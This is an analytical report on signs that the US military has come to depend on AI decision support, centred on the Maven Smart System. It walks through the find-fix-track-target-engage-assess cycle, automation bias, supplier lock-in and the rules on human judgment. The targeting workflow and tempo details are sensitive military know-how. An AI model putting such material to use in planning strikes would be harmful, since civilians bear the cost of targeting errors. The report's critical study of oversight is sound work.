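# Indicators that militaries have come to depend on AI in their decisions

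## How military decisions use AI, and what dependence means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images for possible targets, combine reports from many sensors, compare ways of carrying out a strike and plan supply. Most of this software consists of decision-support systems, which gather data and offer findings or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Commanders stress this difference. In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that AI tools sifted data in seconds but humans always made the final decision to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

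Computers have helped with military decisions for decades. Older tools follow fixed rules, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) explain in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and an officer can redo the sum on paper. Software that has learned patterns from large volumes of data is much harder to check in this way. The paper also questions the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens the person's role in the decision, when it may sometimes weaken that role. An outsider would have trouble telling which is happening, since an officer approves the strike either way. The problem of dependence is therefore how to know whether decisions would fail, slow sharply or come out differently without the AI, and whether the people who approve its output still check it.

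### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the platform US commands use to combine sensor data, find targets and manage operations. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to military units. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it and built the platform. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, now use it. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

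Maven is closer to a shared map with several kinds of software behind it than to the single AI people often take it to be. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, helps distinguish those kinds of software.

Computer vision finds and labels objects in satellite images and drone video, and marks possible targets on the screen with a yellow box. The 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that did the most to develop the platform, uses these models to identify missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships, and the detections reach the whole staff in real time, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. An analyst can look at the picture and see that a model has boxed the wrong thing, but a missed object is harder to catch because somebody has to look at the images in which the model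 found nothing.

Data fusion joins records from different sources and places them on a map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Much of this is probably ordinary data engineering with little machine learning, but it may be the part that users would miss first. Its typical errors would be mundane, such as a position that is six hours old or a vehicle that appears twice because two sensors reported it.

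Language models, the technology behind chatbots, came last. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that they can search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Their errors are hard to notice because the text is fluent. For instance, a summary may drop a caveat from the original report, and catching the omission requires someone to read the original, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

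An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. CSIS repeats the estimate but gives no method for it, so it is best read as an insider's rough estimate.

### One strike, step by step

American doctrine prescribes six steps for a target that may soon move: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The targeting cycle is this whole sequence, from finding a possible target, through checking and approving it, to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) sets out what people must do at each step. Targets known well in advance go through a longer planning process. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of *JP 3-60* that opens the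 way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which draws on documents that Bloomberg had seen. The walk-through below follows the 2018 text.

Suppose that the target is a truck-mounted missile launcher at the edge of a wood.

First, somebody has to find the launcher. When Project Maven began, analysts commonly spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* that Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, gave to Congress. Plenty of footage went unwatched. CSIS quotes a satellite company's chief technology officer, who estimated that one analyst would have needed 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Now a model scans the pictures as they arrive, and the analyst starts with a box already drawn around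 the launcher. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Stanley said in September that commanders now get new satellite imagery in minutes instead of hours, with the detections already marked.

To fix a target, people confirm what the object is, which doctrine calls positive identification, find its exact position and estimate how long it will stay there. Analysts used to assemble the evidence from separate systems, sometimes collecting printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that 97 percent of the time went on gathering the data and 3 percent on analysing it. The platform now overlays the radar, video and intercepted signals. A person still validates the label, a step CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. Whether this step amounts to a check depends on what the person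 looks at before approving the label.

Tracking means keeping the launcher under observation until the strike has had its effect. If the track breaks, the staff go back to fixing and perhaps to finding. According to Stanley, they used to copy detections by hand across eight or nine systems. Today everyone sees the same map update.

People make most of the judgments in the fourth step, which is also called "target". Operations staff establish that attacking the launcher fits the commander's guidance, that the law of war and the rules of engagement permit it, and that no restriction protects the site. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and nominate an option, which someone with the authority approves or refuses. Where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid basing the decision on a numerical process alone. Partway through this step, software now proposes and ranks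 aircraft or other weapons for the strike, and shows the time to strike, the distance and the fuel.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine what a more capable version would do. The target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The officer, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the risk to bystanders. All three exercise judgment, but they are judging options the software selected. If it left out a slower option with a smaller bomb, none of them decided against that option.

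During engagement, the order goes to the crew, and checks on the target's identity continue throughout the attack. Before Maven, staff requested permission, matched munitions and passed on approvals by hand. Now a user can send the order from the same screen that first showed the launcher. Finally, someone assesses the damage and may recommend a second strike. The platform shows the video and stores the assessment. This is convenient but risky, because a mistaken identification recorded at the first step can remain in the record through the final assessment.

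### Use, reliance and dependence

A staff uses an AI system when the system's output enters their work at all. They rely on it when they act on that output instead of doing the work themselves, though they still could. They depend on it when they can no longer do the work themselves in the time available and to the same standard. The 100,000 Maven accounts measure use, but they don't show how many of the account holders could find the launcher some other way.

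An AI system is load-bearing if its loss or an undetected error would stop, slow or change decisions in ways the people present could not fully make up for. The definition counts only the people present because a reserve of trained analysts who could arrive next month cannot help with decisions that must be made tonight.

Two tests follow from the definition. The first is to ask what would happen if the system became unavailable because a network failed, a supplier withdrew or an enemy attacked the computers. According to Stanley, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 war. Such a loss would be obvious, and the unit would need a fallback, meaning the staff, skills, data and procedures to do the task without the AI. The second test is to ask what would happen if the system kept running but was wrong. Nothing would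 signal the error, so the outcome would depend on whether a reviewer spotted it before the weapon was fired. A command can test for the first problem by switching the system off in an exercise, and for the second by planting known mistakes among the outputs.

The harm from losing a program can differ greatly from the harm its mistakes cause, as an invented example shows. A headquarters handles sixty targets a day with two programs. The first matches each target with an aircraft and a weapon. A match takes two hours by hand, so without the program four planners on twelve-hour shifts could make only twenty-four a day, and thirty-six targets would wait. But the program's mistakes do little harm, because every aircrew recalculates range and fuel before take-off and sends back any plan that fails. The second program compares each target with a list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites.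 A sergeant with a map could do the same in four minutes per target, or four hours a day, so losing the program would barely affect the headquarters. But last week's update failed, leaving a new clinic off the list. The program therefore clears a target it should have flagged, and the aircraft takes off because nobody has checked the map.

The headquarters fails the first test but passes the second on the matching program, and it passes the first but fails the second on the protected-sites program. Failing either test is enough to show dependence, so the headquarters depends on both programs. An exercise that only switched the programs off would have missed its dependence on the more dangerous one.

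Two habits, both studied at length in experiments, partly determine how well people handle silent errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. The sergeant who trusts the green tick shows this bias, as does the analyst who opens only images with a yellow box. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. For example, an analyst who once saw the software mistake a hay baler for a launcher might now dismiss its correct detections too.

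Distrust can also be well founded. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers working on Maven with the 18th Airborne Corps began as sceptics and came round with experience, but still disabled algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. It is encouraging that they noticed the error and were willing to go on without the tool. But the evidence is narrow, because it comes from interviews in 2023 and early 2024 with people close to the system's development, who had reason to watch it closely. A general fall in accuracy is also easier to notice than a single wrong detection from a system that is otherwise working well.

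### A model, a platform, or AI as such

It also matters what would be lost. At the lowest level, a command may depend on a particular model, and the fallback is another company's model. For a time Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model behind Maven's text functions on classified networks, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted in 2026 that "we were single-threaded on one vendor". The Pentagon's order to remove Claude that year tested that fallback in practice.

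The platform sits above the model and includes the data connections, the approval workflows and the map that everyone has learned to read. Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic. If that is right, a command can change models more easily, but only within Palantir's product. The platform itself becomes no easier to replace, and may become harder, since each new model it offers gives users another reason to stay. A fallback for the platform would require either a second platform or the old systems in working order, and data that can move between them.

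The broadest dependence is on AI as such, where the staff could not do the job without a model from some supplier. The fallback is people who know how to do the work and still practise it. Evidence about one level of dependence does not carry over to another. A command that swaps one model for another over a weekend has not shown that it can work without one. Conversely, Michael blamed the difficulty of adding other models on the labour of integrating software into protected classified systems. That difficulty is a real weakness, but it is little evidence of whether analysts have stopped thinking for themselves.

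### How dependence grows without a decision

Officials formally decide to adopt AI. In March 2026, for example, the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own continuing line in the budget. But a military can lose the ability to work without the system without anyone ordering it, as a by-product of choices that each look sensible.

Staffing is the clearest route to dependence. Probasco reports that in exercises the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, widely seen as the most efficient in US history, with roughly 20 people where the earlier cell used more than 2,000. Results from an exercise may not hold in war, and the two headcounts may not cover quite the same jobs. But even if the comparison is off by a factor of five, the smaller cell could not do the same work by the old method. In Iraq and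 Afghanistan, as Stanley put it, "scaling operations meant scaling people". An army that has reassigned those people cannot call them back when a server goes down.

Tempo has a similar effect. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. They struck 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Once a campaign plan assumes that rate, the manual method is too slow to be a fallback, even if every analyst remembers it perfectly. Commanders who lost the software would have to strike far fewer targets or do far less checking. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target.

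Meanwhile, older procedures are falling out of use. Stanley told the September conference covered by Defense One that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* reports that the Army is building the platform into staff education and planned an eight-hour operator course. It quotes the Army's training lead as saying that Maven "is being fielded so fast". The Marine Corps has ordered its units to use a new app for situation reports, which Maven will house, according to DefenseScoop. It also widened its Maven licensing on 1 October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of deskilling, in which people who repeatedly defer to the machine become less able to make complex assessments on their own. Turnover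 could have the same effect on a unit sooner, because lieutenants who learned the job on Maven never had the older skills, and after a few years of postings nobody in the unit may have them.

The older methods also had flaws. American analysts once kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew the links between them in PowerPoint. According to Lawfare, when Palantir's earlier software reached Afghanistan in 2011 and combined the data, it revealed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times. Few officers would want to return to those methods, and many of the old systems and posts are gone. A command that wants a fallback will probably have to design a new one and keep people in practice on it, which would reduce the savings that made the software attractive.

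## Three views of the dependence

Whether a fallback is worth maintaining depends on what could go wrong without one, and the people who study or run these systems disagree about that. Some lawyers and political scientists, many of them in Europe, believe officers are losing real control over the decisions they sign. Several analysts in Washington reply that trained officers keep that control and can use it better with AI. The Pentagon's leaders want the military to depend on AI and worry mainly about who supplies it. These camps overlap, and some people who warn about lost judgment also favour the software.

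### Approval as a formality

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. A person controls a decision to use force only if they can judge whether the machine's finding is true, foresee what acting on it would do, and reject it.
2. Decision-support software settles in advance which findings and options that person sees.
3. Working at the software's pace leaves too little time to look behind them.
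4. People in this position mostly accept what is in front of them.

They conclude that approval becomes a formality, even if a person approves every strike.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, give the fullest defence of the first premise. They start from meaningful human control, a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons that requires a person to understand a decision to use force and be able to change it. With decision support, somebody always takes part in the decision, so they ask what that person is there to do. The person is there to be legally responsible, to make the choice as a moral agent and, most important here, to act as a fail-safe by noticing when the system has gone wrong. A colonel who approves strikes but cannot tell a right output from a wrong one is not a fail-safe. Amoroso and colleagues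 call the result a "procedural façade of control".

Dependence on AI also raises a legal concern. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and there is no formula for weighing the two. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that relying too heavily on computed estimates may displace the contextual judgment the rule requires and make civilian harm seem normal. For instance, an estimate of four civilian deaths looks the same on the screen whether or not the analyst knows that the street fills up on market days. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that scholars have studied autonomous weapons closely but decision support comparatively little.

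The clearest statement of the second premise comes from the American military's university. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe how software ranks, frames and narrows information before an officer sees it, and so partly shapes the decision in advance. They add that news of a strike's effects comes back through the same data systems that informed the strike. Suppose a model labels a farm truck as a missile launcher and an aircraft destroys the truck. If the same model then examines the wreck, it may well record a destroyed launcher, and the staff will count the strike as evidence that the model works.

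The third premise concerns time, and Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two ways of running short of it. In one, the situation imposes the limit. A nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, so some planners hope that AI will detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think. But a good average record doesn't show whether today's alarm is real. Models can also make mistakes that no human observer would make, and the reasons for their outputs are seldom clear, so somebody has to verify the alarm. Suppose the software raises it four minutes before human analysts would have reported a launch, and confirming it takes six. Leaders who wait for confirmation then have two minutes less than they would have had without the software, while those who don't wait gain four minutes, but only to decide what to do about an unverified alarm. A staff could limit the loss by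 keeping its analysts at work alongside the software, if it hasn't already moved them to other jobs.

In other cases, commanders create the shortage themselves. Amoroso and colleagues take their example from press reports on Israel's campaign in Gaza, in which anonymous soldiers described pressure to approve targets as fast as software produced them. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, similarly argues that judgment becomes procedural when commanders come to measure success by the speed and scale of targeting. This kind of shortage is easier to fix, at least in principle, because a commander who set the pace can slow it down.

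The last premise rests on psychology and career incentives. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people build the best story they can from the information they see and give little thought to what is missing. An officer reviewing a list of targets usually doesn't see the evidence against each one. An officer who overrides the system and is wrong will also take the blame personally, whereas one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the software. So even an unbiased officer with a mild doubt has a reason to keep quiet.

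Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, adds a historical argument. Since the 1960s, navies and armies have automated air defence because incoming missiles were too fast for people to handle. Operators went from controlling the systems to supervising them, with little to do for long stretches and then a few seconds to authorise an attack. Bode finds that such problems contributed to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. States kept using the systems, and over the decades they came to treat this limited supervision as an acceptable amount of human control, without openly deciding to. If she is right, a military can meet its own standard of human control even when its operators have very little control.

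The argument describes a plausible way for approval to become a formality. It fits best where the list of targets is long and a target may move within minutes, and much less well where a staff has studied a bridge for three weeks. Bode chose her air-defence cases because they ended in disaster, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an operator looked at the screen, disagreed and was right. The fourth premise is a claim about how officers behave, which theory alone cannot establish.

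### Trained people in charge

One might expect the other side to defend the person in the loop. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), does nearly the opposite. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writes that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, which is close to what Bode says. They disagree about what follows. Kahn, her CSET colleague Emelia Probasco and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, belong to a camp whose case goes roughly like this:

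1. People working without AI make lethal mistakes too.
2. Rejecting sound advice also costs lives.
3. Software that gathers the information can leave people more time to judge it.
4. Armed forces can train and test their users more thoroughly than almost any other employer.

On this view, people who hand tasks to a machine can remain in charge, as long as their service has prepared them for it.

The first premise sets the standard of comparison for AI-assisted targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, recall that NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and that an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Large staffs and elaborate procedures did not prevent either strike. Officers joked to the two researchers that Microsoft Office was still their primary weapon system. A critic therefore needs to show not just that AI-assisted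 targeting goes wrong, but that it does so more often, or more badly, than the alternative.

Kahn supports the second premise with an example from naval aviation. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot's hands stay off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual instructs the pilot to "remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely, and the pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. In a targeting cell, algorithm aversion could similarly kill people if the software correctly warned that a building was a clinic and a tired officer dismissed the warning. A rule that made officers more suspicious of every output would help them catch some targets misidentified as launchers, but it would also lead them to strike some clinics that the software had identified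 correctly.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco focus on time. They imagine software that plans ammunition deliveries in minutes, a task that now takes staffs hours. The staff could use the saved hours to react faster, or to examine the plan and consider alternatives, in which case AI would improve human judgment. But time saved to react faster can't also be used to review the plan, and the two researchers recognize this problem. The risks they list include pressure from superiors to cut both the time and the people involved in a decision, which would also leave a force less able to cope if the system failed. They also worry that officers will cross-check less because they assume the software has done it for them.

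Kahn's confidence rests mostly on the fourth premise. Companies can't do much about how their customers use a chatbot, but an army can require its personnel to pass a course, write the procedure into doctrine and punish people who ignore it. Militaries also have decades of experience using automated systems under pressure, and they already know how to assign responsibility for accidents such as a ship running aground. The two camps are closer on training than they sound. Amoroso and colleagues also want it, but they ask for "reflective skepticism" and think knowing how to operate the system is not enough.

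This optimism is best justified in cases like the catapult. Every launch poses nearly the same physical problem, crews have done it many thousands of times, and everyone on deck knows within seconds whether it worked, so people can learn how far to trust the machine. Targeting offers few of these advantages. The enemy hides and changes his methods, and a staff may never find out whether the truck it destroyed was a launcher. The feedback loop that Annett and Giordano describe would make learning even harder, because the staff would be learning from the software's own reports of its success. Training could still help, but someone would have to supply the missing feedback, for example by planting errors and later telling reviewers which ones they had missed.

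A similar dispute concerns whether military AI protects civilians. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* notes the claim that AI makes operations more accurate and limits civilian harm, but responds that reports from Gaza suggest it can make unlawful harm worse. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think either could be true, depending on how well leaders build the system and oversee its use. That seems right, but it makes their position conditional. People can stay in charge, but whether they do will depend on choices that a military service in a hurry may not make. Probasco appears to have grown more worried about this. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) records that she published an essay of the same title in August on how AI could affect human judgment.

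### Dependence by choice

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, became alarmed about the military's dependence on AI after Anthropic asked Palantir whether American forces had used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a hint that the company might cut off access. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that Michael began to imagine the software failing, or refusing an instruction, during the next operation. He told the defence secretary, and the leadership realised how much it relied on one company. "I need redundancy," Michael said in March, by which time he was bringing in Anthropic's competitors.

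He didn't conclude that the Pentagon should rely less on AI. Set out as an argument, the official position looks like this:

1. AI makes military decisions faster, and a force that wants to win needs the speed.
2. Depending on a good tool is normal, provided that it will be there when needed.
3. The main threat to its being there is a single supplier that fails, refuses or tampers with the product.
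4. Competing models can do each other's work.

The sensible policy is then to build on AI and buy it from several companies.

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the first premise policy in his March memo on Maven. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* quotes the memo, which gives AI-enabled decision-making a central place in the plan to connect all American sensors and forces.

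Satellite navigation is perhaps the best defence of the second premise. Ships, aircraft and guided bombs rely on it, and few crews could do the same work as quickly with a chart and a sextant, yet we don't usually say that their captains have lost command. Armed forces took the gain in accuracy, accepted that an enemy might jam the signal, and kept other means of navigation. For example, Kahn's history of precision weapons describes American kits from the late 1990s that turned ordinary bombs into guided ones. The kits were designed with a second method alongside satellite navigation, inertial guidance, which works out a bomb's position from its own movements. By this reasoning, it is irrelevant that a staff couldn't find 340 targets a day by hand, just as no one expects a bomber crew to match a guided bomb with a 1940s bombsight.

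The comparison with satellite navigation is good up to a point. A position has one correct answer, and a crew can often check it against a landmark. There may be no similar way to check whether a man carrying a pipe is a fighter. The captain also still chooses the destination, whereas targeting software proposes targets. A jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost the signal, so jamming is less like a wrong detection than spoofing is, in which an enemy sends false signals and the display shows the wrong place without any warning. Sailors and pilots worry a good deal about spoofing, which suggests that errors without warning are the harder problem even in satellite navigation.

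Ownership also differs, which supports Michael's view. The US government runs the American navigation satellites, so no supplier can change the terms on which it uses them. Private companies own the language models. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warns that relying on these companies limits the Pentagon's ability to see how its most sensitive software works and to control it. But this suggests that the number of suppliers matters less than who can inspect the system and who can switch it off. American forces relied heavily on one satellite system for decades, but their own government ran it. Using closed models from four companies would protect the Pentagon from a refusal by any one of them, but it still couldn't see how the models work.

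Michael's remedy depends on the fourth premise, that the models are interchangeable. He told a conference in March that the leading models supported very similar workflows, that he expected minimal disruption from replacing Claude, and that the models "may all converge", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. By May the Pentagon had deals with eight developers. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) quotes an Oracle executive who expected different models to suit different jobs, such as writing code or targeting. If he is right, a model that replaces another well in one job may replace it poorly in a different one. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, went further than Michael in October, saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations,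 as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Palantir supplies Maven, so he had an obvious interest in saying so.

Convergence makes models easier to swap, which reduces the danger Michael has in mind, but similar models are also likely to make the same mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this algorithmic monoculture. When everyone uses the same models, a force loses the variety of minds that might have noticed what the models miss. Suppose two models each miss one launcher in 20. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same launcher one time in 400 (1/20 × 1/20). If they learned from the same images and fail on the same camouflage, both will miss it one time in 20, and the second model adds nothing. Real models will fall somewhere in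 between. Michael wants several suppliers so that one is always available, and has not presented them as checks on each other, but a headquarters could easily assume that having several suppliers also protects it from errors.

Using several AI suppliers won't keep officers alert, either. Researchers at the Wharton School found that people follow a language model's judgment even when they know it is wrong, a habit they call "cognitive surrender", according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026). Nothing suggests that changing suppliers would end the habit.

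Michael's argument also seems to apply more widely than he applies it. If relying on a single supplier of models is dangerous, relying on a single supplier of the platform through which every command uses them presumably is too. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could lock itself in for a decade if Palantir's product became the main platform for command and control. The best reply is probably that a platform supplier has less reason to refuse a lawful order than a company that sets limits on how the military may use its model, though the military could lose a supplier in other ways.

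### How they would read the same headquarters

An inspector would look for different things depending on which of the three positions they held. Suppose an inspector visited a headquarters and returned with the six findings below. None of the people named has assessed such a list, so the entries are inferences from what they have argued.

| Finding | Bode, Dorsey and Bo, Amoroso and colleagues | Kahn, Probasco | Michael, Feinberg |
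|---|---|---|---|
| Officers approve 98 percent of targets, usually within half a minute | A clear warning | Depends on how often the software is right and how hard the check is | The speed they wanted |
| Analysts switched off an accurate detector after one bad mistake | Some comfort, since they can still refuse | A clear warning: they are rejecting good advice | A problem for trainers |
| Operators know the menus but have never seen the software fail | A clear warning | A clear warning | A problem for trainers |
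| One company supplies every language model | A side issue | A weakness if the company fails | A clear warning |
| The staff changed models in a weekend and missed no deadlines | Irrelevant to whether anyone checks | Good, if somebody tested the new model first | Proof that the policy works |
| Three-quarters of the analysts have moved to other jobs | A clear warning | A warning if nobody practises the old skills | A saving |

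Bode and Kahn would both give little weight to a seventh finding, that the rules require a commander to approve every strike. They would want to know what the commander can do before approving it. American officials, by contrast, cite this rule as their main assurance.

A very high approval rate, the indicator in the top row, does not prove rubber-stamping, though critics tend to read it that way. If the software produces 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong, perfect reviewers would approve 98 percent. Reviewers who never looked at anything would approve 100 percent, only two percentage points more. An outsider who doesn't know the software's error rate therefore can't interpret the approval rate. The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, would be 100 percent for the perfect reviewers and zero for those who never looked.

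### Where they disagree about facts

Measurement cannot settle the part of the dispute that is about values. Suppose that software whose decisions people approved only nominally killed fewer civilians than a careful human staff. Kahn's argument would give her a reason to accept it, perhaps with more training. Amoroso and colleagues would still want a person to make the choice as a moral agent and be accountable for it, and Bode includes human dignity among the goals that control might serve. But most of the argument depends on four factual questions.

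The critics' conclusion requires that reviewers catch few of the machine's errors under working conditions, and Kahn's requires that training help them catch more. Michael says little about whether reviewers catch errors. This is the largest gap in Michael's argument, because an undetected error does the same damage whichever company sold the model. Any measure of how well reviewers catch errors would also have to count the correct outputs they reject, since they could catch every error by rejecting every output.

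Whether reviewers have time to check each decision is partly a matter of division. Ten reviewers who each spend twelve hours a day only on checking have 7,200 minutes between them. At the Iran campaign's 340 strikes a day, they could spend about 21 minutes on each strike. At the thousand decisions an hour that Army leaders hope for, they could spend 18 seconds on each decision. The real figures depend on how many reviewers there are and how many rejected targets they also had to examine, and reviewers may not use all the time available. Still, a commander who knows the staffing and the tempo can work out the most checking that could have taken place, which is sometimes enough to tell whether the reviewers had time.

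Michael and Sankar point to the replacement of one model by another, but only a removal test, with every model switched off, would show critics whether the staff could do the work without AI. The result would be most informative for Kahn and Probasco, who expect people to supervise software that does work those people used to do. It is unclear how long someone can supervise a task well after they stop performing it. If the staff failed the test, the satellite-navigation argument would still hold only if the force had a second method that didn't rely on the same people.

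Contracts, budgets and training orders are partly public, but catch rates, review times and the results of removal tests would be in the military's own records, if anyone has collected them. When DefenseScoop asked how responsibility for Maven was changing hands, a Pentagon official declined to comment, citing operations security. The former official who spoke to the outlet thought this was a poor excuse, since the department was posting videos of its strikes every day. For now, the critics rely heavily on anonymous soldiers talking to reporters, while the official case relies on statements from the people who bought the system and an executive of the company that sells it.

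## What rules on human judgment require, and what they leave unmeasured

An investigator with every approval log from the Iran campaign would still need a standard to judge them by. The Pentagon's main policy on the subject is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 to govern autonomous weapons. The current version (2023) requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

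### Directive 3000.09

The directive never defines "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because no single level of judgment suits every situation. Judgment in this sense may consist of deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. For example, a ship's captain who expects a missile attack exercises judgment by switching on a gun that then fires at incoming missiles by itself. The same arrangement would be alarming in a city street. According to *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, people must in practice remain able to understand the system, intervene in it and override it.

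Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity when it revised the directive. The flexibility is reasonable, because responding to a missile attack and deciding whether to strike a bridge that will still be there next month call for different amounts of thought. But the directive doesn't set a level of judgment for either case, so nobody can show that a particular officer's judgment fell below it.

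The directive covers autonomous weapons and two related categories. A person watches an operator-supervised weapon and can stop an attack it has begun by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this in urgent cases.

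Software that only recommends targets probably falls outside the directive, which excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". This boundary is odd, because the directive lists cueing and prioritising targets among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may have. The directive therefore applies if a rocket launcher's own computer suggests targets to the crew, but probably not if the same algorithm suggests the same targets from a server at headquarters. A lawyer could reply that the Pentagon's dictionary counts a weapon's related equipment as part of the weapon system, and that Maven is related equipment because it can send a strike order to a crew. This is arguable, but the directive also defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, and the analyst who approves a yellow box around a truck doesn't obviously qualify.

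If a service fielded a new autonomous weapon without the required senior approvals, or never certified its operators' training, the missing paperwork would make the breach easy to document. A failure of judgment would not leave paperwork missing. The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, but it sets no minimum time for a person to decide whether to use the weapon.

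The Pentagon also has five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, which apply beyond weapons and so cover Maven. They call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways and for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but here too "appropriate" is undefined.

The directive is overdue for revision. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum's most exact requirement concerns suppliers: contracts or other means must ensure that no company can disable, or materially change without the government's approval, an AI system that Americans "depend on for their missions". Like Emil Michael, the White House accepts dependence on AI and is concerned about who could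 cut off access to it.

One requirement in the memorandum could help with silent errors. AI systems must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. A command that never checked whether the trucks it destroyed were launchers could not easily claim to be monitoring outcomes.

### What Congress has proposed

Lawmakers in both chambers have used the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 to address human judgment. The House Armed Services Committee's version would cover the software that the directive seems to leave out. It would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute,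 a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He said that a conventional planning staff has people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to trace how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favoured oversight but worried that restrictions would outlast the weaknesses that had justified them. The House text would specify which systems need guidelines but leave the Pentagon to decide how much checking the guidelines require.

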